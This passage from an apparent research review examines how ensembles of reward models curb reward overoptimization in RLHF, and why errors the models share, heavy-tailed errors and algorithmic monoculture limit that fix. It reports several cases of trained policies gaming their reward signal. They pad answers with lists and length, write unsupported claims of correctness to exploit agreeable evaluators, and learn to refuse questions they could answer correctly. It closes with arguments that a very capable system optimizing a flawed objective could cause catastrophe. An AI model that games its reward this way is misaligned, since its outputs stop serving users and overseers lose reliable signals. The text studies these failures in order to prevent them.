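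The researchers combined the reward models' scores in three ways, using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling, they searched up to 12,500 answers per instruction. All three rules reached higher gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization at large n, but the other two rules did not.

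Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain why caution worked. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on the plain average, but only about 20% when the training rule penalized variance. The policy trained on the average was finding answers that some members overrated much more than others. A penalty on disagreement can catch these errors because the members don't share them.

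### What random label noise leaves out

Randomly reversing a quarter of the labels doesn't favour any kind of answer, so it is a less severe test than it may seem. Suppose the gold model prefers the longer answer in half of the pairs. Among the 11,500 wrong labels, the number favouring the longer answer and the number favouring the shorter one would typically differ by only about 100. The longer answer would therefore still win about half of the comparisons, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

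Now suppose the same number of wrong labels came from people who liked long answers, so that every wrong label favoured the longer answer. The longer answer would win 75% of the comparisons. The labels would be as accurate overall as those with random errors, but all five reward models would learn to overrate length.

The gold model's own biases don't count as errors in this experiment, because its scores define which responses are better. If it scores lists higher, a reward model that learns to do the same is correct. The design therefore removes the part of the shared error c_i that comes from biased labels. The ensemble members can still share errors that come from their common pretrained model or from gaps in the training data.

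### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. Using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds, they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members shared a pretraining seed and one whose members each had a different pretraining seed.

They also had to put the members' scores on a common level, because preference data don't determine that level. Otherwise, a model that scored everything low would always supply the lowest score. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

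The reward models looked interchangeable before optimization. The 25 largest reward models for summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the researchers used them to choose the best of 64 summaries. The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy, according to a still larger reward model. The ensembles use the plain average of their members' scores.

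| Parameters in each reward model | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model. Being more cautious, by using the ensemble's lowest score instead of the average, added little. At the largest model size with different pretraining, its win rate was 88.3%, slightly lower than with the average.

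For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate policy for each penalty weight. A smaller penalty allows more optimization. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for the policies' summaries.

| Parameters in each reward model | Penalty weight | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
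| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, quality collapsed at the weakest penalty for single models and both kinds of ensemble, though it fell less for the ensemble whose members had different pretraining. At 770 million parameters, only that ensemble kept improving, and at 3 billion the table shows no decline.

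However, the larger reward model had learned from the same human labels, so it may have shared their errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model that had not seen those labels, to judge the policies trained on the largest reward models. Its judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the policies drifted further from their starting point.

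### Habits that the ensembles rewarded

In the dialogue task, Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. Policies trained on three of the five individual ensemble members wrote lists in about 50% of their answers, as did the policy trained on the average of all five. The human labels showed no direct preference for lists, so the reward models may have learned one from pretraining or from some feature that lists tend to have.

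Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the policies went far beyond anything in the preference data.

The third task rewarded summaries of news articles for being consistent with the article. The policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models may have scored consistency correctly. The error came from using consistency as the measure of a good summary, so even perfectly accurate consistency models would all have given these summaries high scores.

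The reward models did disagree more as training on Reddit summaries progressed. Their rankings of five summaries of the same post became less correlated, especially when the penalty was weak. But if all five summaries are too long, the errors caused by their length are about equal and barely affect the ranking. Afrin and Shihab also proved that an error shared by all the reward models can't be detected from their scores alone.

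### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. In both, ensembles usually beat single reward models, but some overoptimization remained under reinforcement learning when the penalty was weak enough. Greater ensemble diversity can't explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, because the members of their ensembles all shared one pretrained model, and ensembles of that kind performed worse in the other study.

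Differences in the labels are a more likely explanation for why caution helped less in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, random label noise made the ensemble members disagree more, so the cautious rules could catch errors that the members didn't share. Human labels can also contain consistent preferences that every member learns, which would lead the members to make the same errors.

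The length of training may also matter. Coste and colleagues usually trained for 3,000 steps and tracked quality against drift as training progressed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty weight. They point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring answers available at that amount of drift, so early measurements can miss some exploitation.

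Coste and colleagues knew the true value of every answer, so they could measure exactly how much quality an ensemble preserved, but their experiment covered only errors unrelated to biased labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used the kind of labels that developers have, but they did not have people rate the trained policies' answers, so the loss of quality is uncertain. Some readers may have welcomed the extra lists, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people often like them. A gold-model experiment that reversed labels only in favour of longer answers would combine a known true value with a consistent labelling bias.

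### Cheaper ensembles

Several full-sized reward models take a lot of memory during training. To reduce this, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one reward model three separate output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. When scored by a gold model, this did about as well as three separate reward models and avoided the overoptimization seen with a single one. One explanation is that separate fine-tuning adds little diversity beyond what different output layers provide.

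Another option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of adjustments for each member. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) considered it because members that share everything except the output layer may be too similar. LoRA members can have the same problem. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that different random starting values did not produce useful uncertainty estimates, and added a training term that pushes the members' adjustments apart. This makes the members differ more, but it doesn't directly correct a bias in the labels or in the pretrained model.

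Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dispensed with the ensemble. They estimated the uncertainty of a single reward model from how unfamiliar an answer is. Let e be the list of numbers that the model's last internal layer computes for an answer, and let the matrix M summarize those numbers for all the training answers. The uncertainty is

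b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b sets how cautious the estimate is. If e consists of a single feature x, and the N training answers have an average squared value of s² for that feature, this is approximately

b·|x|/(s√N).

The estimate grows in proportion to x, as a feature-driven error does, so it can flag an unusually long answer even if every member of an ensemble would overrate it. But the estimate shrinks as N grows, while an error from biased labels does not, so with enough biased labels the estimate becomes smaller than the error. The guarantee behind the formula assumes that the labels reflect true value.

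*RewardUQ* (2026) brings several such methods into one framework, along with dropout, which gets several scores from one model by randomly switching off some of the numbers in its last layer. Eisenstein and colleagues warned that dropout may fail as ensembles do, because it doesn't measure how far an answer is from the training data.

### Merging reward models into one

Developers can also average the weights of several reward models and use the result as a single model. Write θ_k for the weights of member k and θ̄ for their average. If the members are close together, the score R of any answer is approximately

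R(θ_k) ≈ R(θ̄) + ∇R(θ̄)·(θ_k − θ̄),

where ∇R(θ̄) describes how the score responds to small changes in the weights. The differences θ_k − θ̄ add up to zero over the members, so the average of their scores is approximately R(θ̄). The merged model therefore does roughly what the plain average does at the cost of running one model, and it keeps the shared error. The approximation is most plausible for members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the less effective kind of ensemble in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues.

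Fu and Xue merge parts of a model that were trained together. They make eight copies of some of its layers. The model always uses one copy and selects among the others for each piece of text. After training the model on human preferences, they combine the copies into one. The merged model scored a batch of answers in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds.

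Policies trained on the merged model reached higher gold scores than those trained on a single ordinary reward model, but those scores still peaked and then declined. The improvement over an ensemble was small. A language-model judge preferred the best version's answers to those from a plain-average ensemble 22.0% of the time, preferred the ensemble's answers 17.6% of the time, and called the rest ties. Another version lost to the same ensemble, 17.1% to 11.8%. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it might miss errors that came from the labels.

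### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help developers who keep collecting labels during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy.

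After one round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, they stayed above zero even at high divergence, however the researchers combined the data or the reward models. The most reliable method was to train one reward model on the labels from all rounds and restart from the original policy each time. Averaging either the scores or the weights of reward models from different rounds did not significantly improve on using the latest one.

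Ensembles became more useful when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters. The averaging and lowest-score methods improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooled labels. But every method still showed some overoptimization after four rounds, and most improved little after the third.

New labels can correct errors that an ensemble can't, because they measure true value on the kinds of answer the policy has started to write. If all the reward models overrate very long answers, the gold model will give those answers lower scores in the next round. Averaging in the older reward models brings back scores from models that weren't trained on such answers. Human labellers who prefer long answers would not correct this error.

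### Opposite biases and common ones

Averaging can remove even a large bias if other estimators are biased in the opposite direction. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) provides an example from image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. One reward model tended to give higher scores to bright, vivid and complex images, and another tended to give them lower scores. Training on an ensemble produced images between those extremes and gave the best overall results.

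Language models from different companies may have biases in the same direction. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when it was trained with the true answers.

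When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with unsupported assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever text it is given.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training, as it had before. Most of the evaluators gave high rewards to the same kind of wrong solution.

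The averaging rule was already fairly conservative because it averages logarithms, so a very low probability from one evaluator can lower the reward a lot. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if all four had given it 0.31. The collapse suggests that the policy found solutions that rarely received a very low probability from any of the four evaluators.

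Providing a small number of true answers worked much better than adding evaluators. With the model again evaluating itself, the researchers included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Because the same policy writes all the solutions, penalizing a habit that fails on those problems also discourages it on the rest.

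### Right answers that a panel rejects

Shared errors can also make a panel too harsh. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The models earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and half a point for "I don't know". To encourage caution, Yue and Vance made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the models' answers before training.

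The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the models answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the new questions about former states that they had previously answered correctly. Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When the researchers instead rejected answers at random, often enough to match the abstention that single judges caused, Qwen lost 19% of its correct answers about former states and Llama lost 50%.

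The vote failed because the judges tended to reject the same right answers. In a comparison of four judges, when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also did 76–88% of the time. The policies could still produce the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained by single judges, the models gave the right capital for 90–95% of the former states they had refused to answer about. The problem was not visible in overall accuracy or abstention rates, because the judges changed which questions the models refused more than how many.

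Yue and Vance also tested errors without a pattern. They built a grader that accepted about 35% of wrong answers and chose which ones by a fixed scrambling of the text. After the models were trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new ones. The models had only memorized these individual errors, whereas the judges' doubts about a whole category carried over to new questions.

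## Whether shared error turns disappointment into catastrophe

An overrated winner can still be a good choice. Suppose that true values and errors are normal and independent of each other, and measure both the true value μ and the score V from their averages over the options. Then the expected true value of an option with score V is

E[μ | V] = σ_μ²/(σ_μ² + σ²)·V.

The fraction is the same at every score, so a higher score always means a higher true value on average. If σ_μ and σ are both 1, half of the winner's lead is real. In the earlier example with thirty options, the winner was worth 1.44 more than average and was overestimated by the same amount. With a million options, both figures rise to 3.44, so the person choosing is more disappointed but still gets a better option.

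Errors that the estimators share don't change this by themselves. With r at 0.4, an unlimited ensemble has an error variance of 0.4, so 71% of the winner's lead is real. Shared error keeps that figure below 100%, but the real part of the lead is still a gain.

A forum post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves a more general version that doesn't need normal distributions. Suppose errors are independent of true value, and someone picks at random among the options that score at least t. Among options with error x, those that qualify have a true value of at least t − x, and the average of everything above a cutoff can't be lower than the overall average. This holds for every x, so selection is never worse than a random pick on average. The proof works whether the error is shared or private, so selection can do harm on average only if errors depend on true value.

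### When worse options have larger errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal model to errors that are correlated with true value. The fraction becomes

(σ_μ² + Cov(μ,e))/(σ_μ² + σ² + 2Cov(μ,e)),

where e is the error. They assume that true value varies more than the error does, which keeps the fraction positive. If the error varies more, a strongly negative covariance makes the fraction negative, and higher scores then mean lower true value.

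The highest-scoring option could be worse than a random pick if a policy writes most confidently when its answers have the least substance. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, all estimators share an error with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between the true values and that error is −0.75. The highest-scoring of thirty options is then worth 0.72 less than a random pick. If each estimator also has a private error with a standard deviation of 2, the loss with a single estimator is only 0.42, because the private error makes the choice more random. Averaging many estimators removes the private error and brings the loss back to 0.72.

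An estimator can also do harm without bias. Suppose half the answers to a question are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. The estimator's errors are normal and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. Of the answers that score above 1, 62% are good, compared with 50% of those above 2 and 6% of those above 4. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that with normal errors, strong selection converges on the true value at which the errors vary most, even if that is the worst one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but extreme errors are more common on worse options. The expected true value of the selected option then falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

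Averaging helps in these cases if the extra spread on bad options is private, but not if all the estimators share it.

Gui and colleagues also looked for harmful selection in real reward models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average, and all six involved programming. For three of these reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points worse than picking one at random. Independent errors can't produce that result, so these models' errors probably depend on whether a program is correct.

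The other 59 combinations are reassuring only for searches of about that size. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect on a best-of-32 choice, but it affects most choices among 1,000 answers. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can show that a larger search is safe.

### Errors with heavy tails

Even independent errors can make strong selection useless if very large errors are common enough. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table uses the earlier example of good and bad answers, except that both kinds now have the same error distribution. It shows the share of good answers among those that score above a cutoff. The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x².

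| Cutoff | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

A good answer can reach a high cutoff with a slightly smaller error than a bad one. If errors are normally distributed, that small difference makes the good answer far more likely to reach the cutoff. But under a power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so being good hardly improves an answer's chances.

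*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are independent of true value. It proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the overall average as the cutoff rises, provided true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit. "Catastrophic" here means only that strong selection gains nothing over the starting point, which is a mild outcome if the starting point was safe.

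They also show that a penalty on drift from the starting policy may not help. Suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, and a policy gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand instead of one time in a billion. The average error rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. If the policy instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in a million, the average error rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. The policy gets a much higher reward while almost all its answers stay the same. Best-of-n is less exposed because it has to find such answers by chance. For a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the winner's reward by a power of log n.

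Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two and found that both gave approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, scores. They tested Starling 7B-alpha on text written by a language model and a smaller reward model on random token sequences. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above a typical answer, and a language model would almost never write it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible answers. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on true value.

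### How combining scores changes the tail

The central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution, and the far tail behaves differently. The theorem therefore doesn't support the suggestion, made in a comment under the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out heavy tails.

Suppose each of J estimators has a private error that exceeds a large x with probability x^(−α). For the average to exceed x, the errors must add up to more than Jx. With power laws, the likeliest way is for one of them to exceed Jx on its own. There are J candidates for that one, so

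P(average error > x) ≈ J·(Jx)^(−α) = J^(1−α)·x^(−α).

Averaging independent power-law errors leaves the exponent α unchanged. It makes large errors rarer by a constant factor if α is above 1, and more common if α is below 1. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that when the mean is infinite (α up to 1), averaging independent errors of a standard power-law form raises the chance of exceeding every threshold.

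The median of five scores has a large error only if at least three of the private errors are large, and the lowest score has one only if all five are. The tail of the k-th largest of several independent errors behaves like the k-th power of a single error's tail, as *On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics* (2015) sets out, so the exponent becomes 3α for the median and 5α for the lowest score. The table shows the results for α = 2.

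| Score used | Chance of error above x | Chance of error above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimator | x⁻² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average of five | x⁻²/5 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Median of five | 10x⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 billion |
| Lowest of five | x⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The median and the lowest score still have power-law tails, so extremely strong selection would fail with them too, though it would have to be much stronger first. Taking the lowest score also makes large underestimates about five times as common, because any one estimator can cause them.

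None of these rules changes the tail of a shared error, because adding c_i to all five of an option's scores adds c_i to their average, median and minimum. If the shared error exceeds 100 on one option in a million, the median's chance of such an error is about one in a million instead of one in 100 billion, and adding estimators won't reduce it.

The correlation r mostly reflects ordinary errors, so it doesn't show whether the estimators share their largest ones. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and r doesn't exist.

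### One value model used for many decisions

Firms usually make many decisions, and independent errors partly cancel out over them. Let ρ now be the correlation between the errors in different decisions, rather than between options in one choice. Over N decisions, the average error has variance

ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/N.

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 investments, and the error in each has a standard deviation of $1 million. If the errors are independent, the average error has a standard deviation of about $32,000. If the correlation between them is 0.1, that figure rises to about $318,000, and making more investments barely reduces it. A common error may cancel when the firm compares options, but the losses it causes add up over all 1,000 investments.

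The firm may not notice a shared error until the results come in, because it can't detect one from the scores alone. Suppose a lender's models overrate one kind of borrower, the lender approves 1,000 loans a month to such borrowers, and defaults take two years to appear. By then the lender has made 24,000 of these loans.

The same applies when many firms use one model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can reduce the quality of decisions even in normal conditions. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is an algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better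 if neither used it. When both use it, the second firm to hire gets the runner-up on a ranking whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas a separate evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. With a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm changes who is hired but not how many people are hired. In their simulation of 1,000 candidates, where the algorithms' errors were independent, separate algorithms chose better candidates than a single shared one, but a shared ensemble that averaged the separate estimates did best. They point out that separate algorithms would have a smaller advantage in practice because their errors are correlated.

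Their case also rests on competition. A firm that finds new information can hire good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan report that if firms can choose whether to use a shared ranking, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one that results. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. These results put an upper limit on the value firms lose by hiring the wrong people, but they don't cover decisions in which one mistake could cause a huge loss.

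Hedden and Raghavan take one objection more seriously. If everyone relies on the same record of past results, an unlucky start can lead everyone to abandon a good option, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In their simulations, groups that didn't share results identified the better of two options more often. Monoculture can therefore delay outside feedback as well as spread an error.

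Choosing different suppliers may not make errors much more independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable language models from different companies made more correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. When the agents received misleading information, prices strayed five to seven times as far from their correct level as they did with random traders alone.

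### Whether the losses can be undone

Correlation between decisions doesn't raise the expected loss by itself. Suppose 100 firms each rely on a model that has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaws are independent, one firm fails on average, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If all the firms use the same model, the average is still one failure, but there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all do.

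The two cases are equally bad if the harms from each failure simply add up. They differ if surviving firms can take over from a failed one, because one failure is then only a setback, while the failure of all 100 may be permanent. People who regard shared error as mere disappointment have to assume that losses are roughly additive, or that someone can correct the model before too many decisions depend on it.

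In standard models of correlated trading in financial markets, risk falls as soon as traders stop relying on the same signal. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this is no longer true once people have come to depend on AI for their own thinking.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most direct argument for how a flawed objective could lead to disaster. They accept that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective were benign, and that developers could usually fix the objective. They worry about a very capable system that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes. A robot controlled by a random network falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world to get a high score. They call a result catastrophic if its value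 falls below a threshold set between the values of those two cases.

Under their conditions, a designer can avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want, or by limiting the system's capability. An ensemble does little to change this, because reward models trained on the same preference labels can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do. In their model, limiting capability by the right amount also produces valuable results, even with a flawed objective.

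Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) treated human value as a set of attributes and found conditions under which any objective that omits one of them leads to disaster. If every estimator in an ensemble omits the same attribute, their average omits it too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds a condition under which even an objective that depends on every attribute can be catastrophic. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the results on heavy tails to argue for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI.

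Arguments that shared error leads to catastrophe also assume that the system can reach outcomes far outside the range in which its objective was accurate, that those outcomes are very bad, and that nobody corrects the objective in time. None of these assumptions holds for choosing among 32 draft answers if someone checks the chosen answer before using it. All three could hold for an autonomous system that runs a power grid if a single failure did lasting damage before its operators could intervene.

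In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the outcome can be fairly good if the designer optimizes gradually and keeps changing which attributes the objective includes, as a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains. This requires outside feedback, because the designer has to notice which attributes are getting worse while there is still time to restore them.
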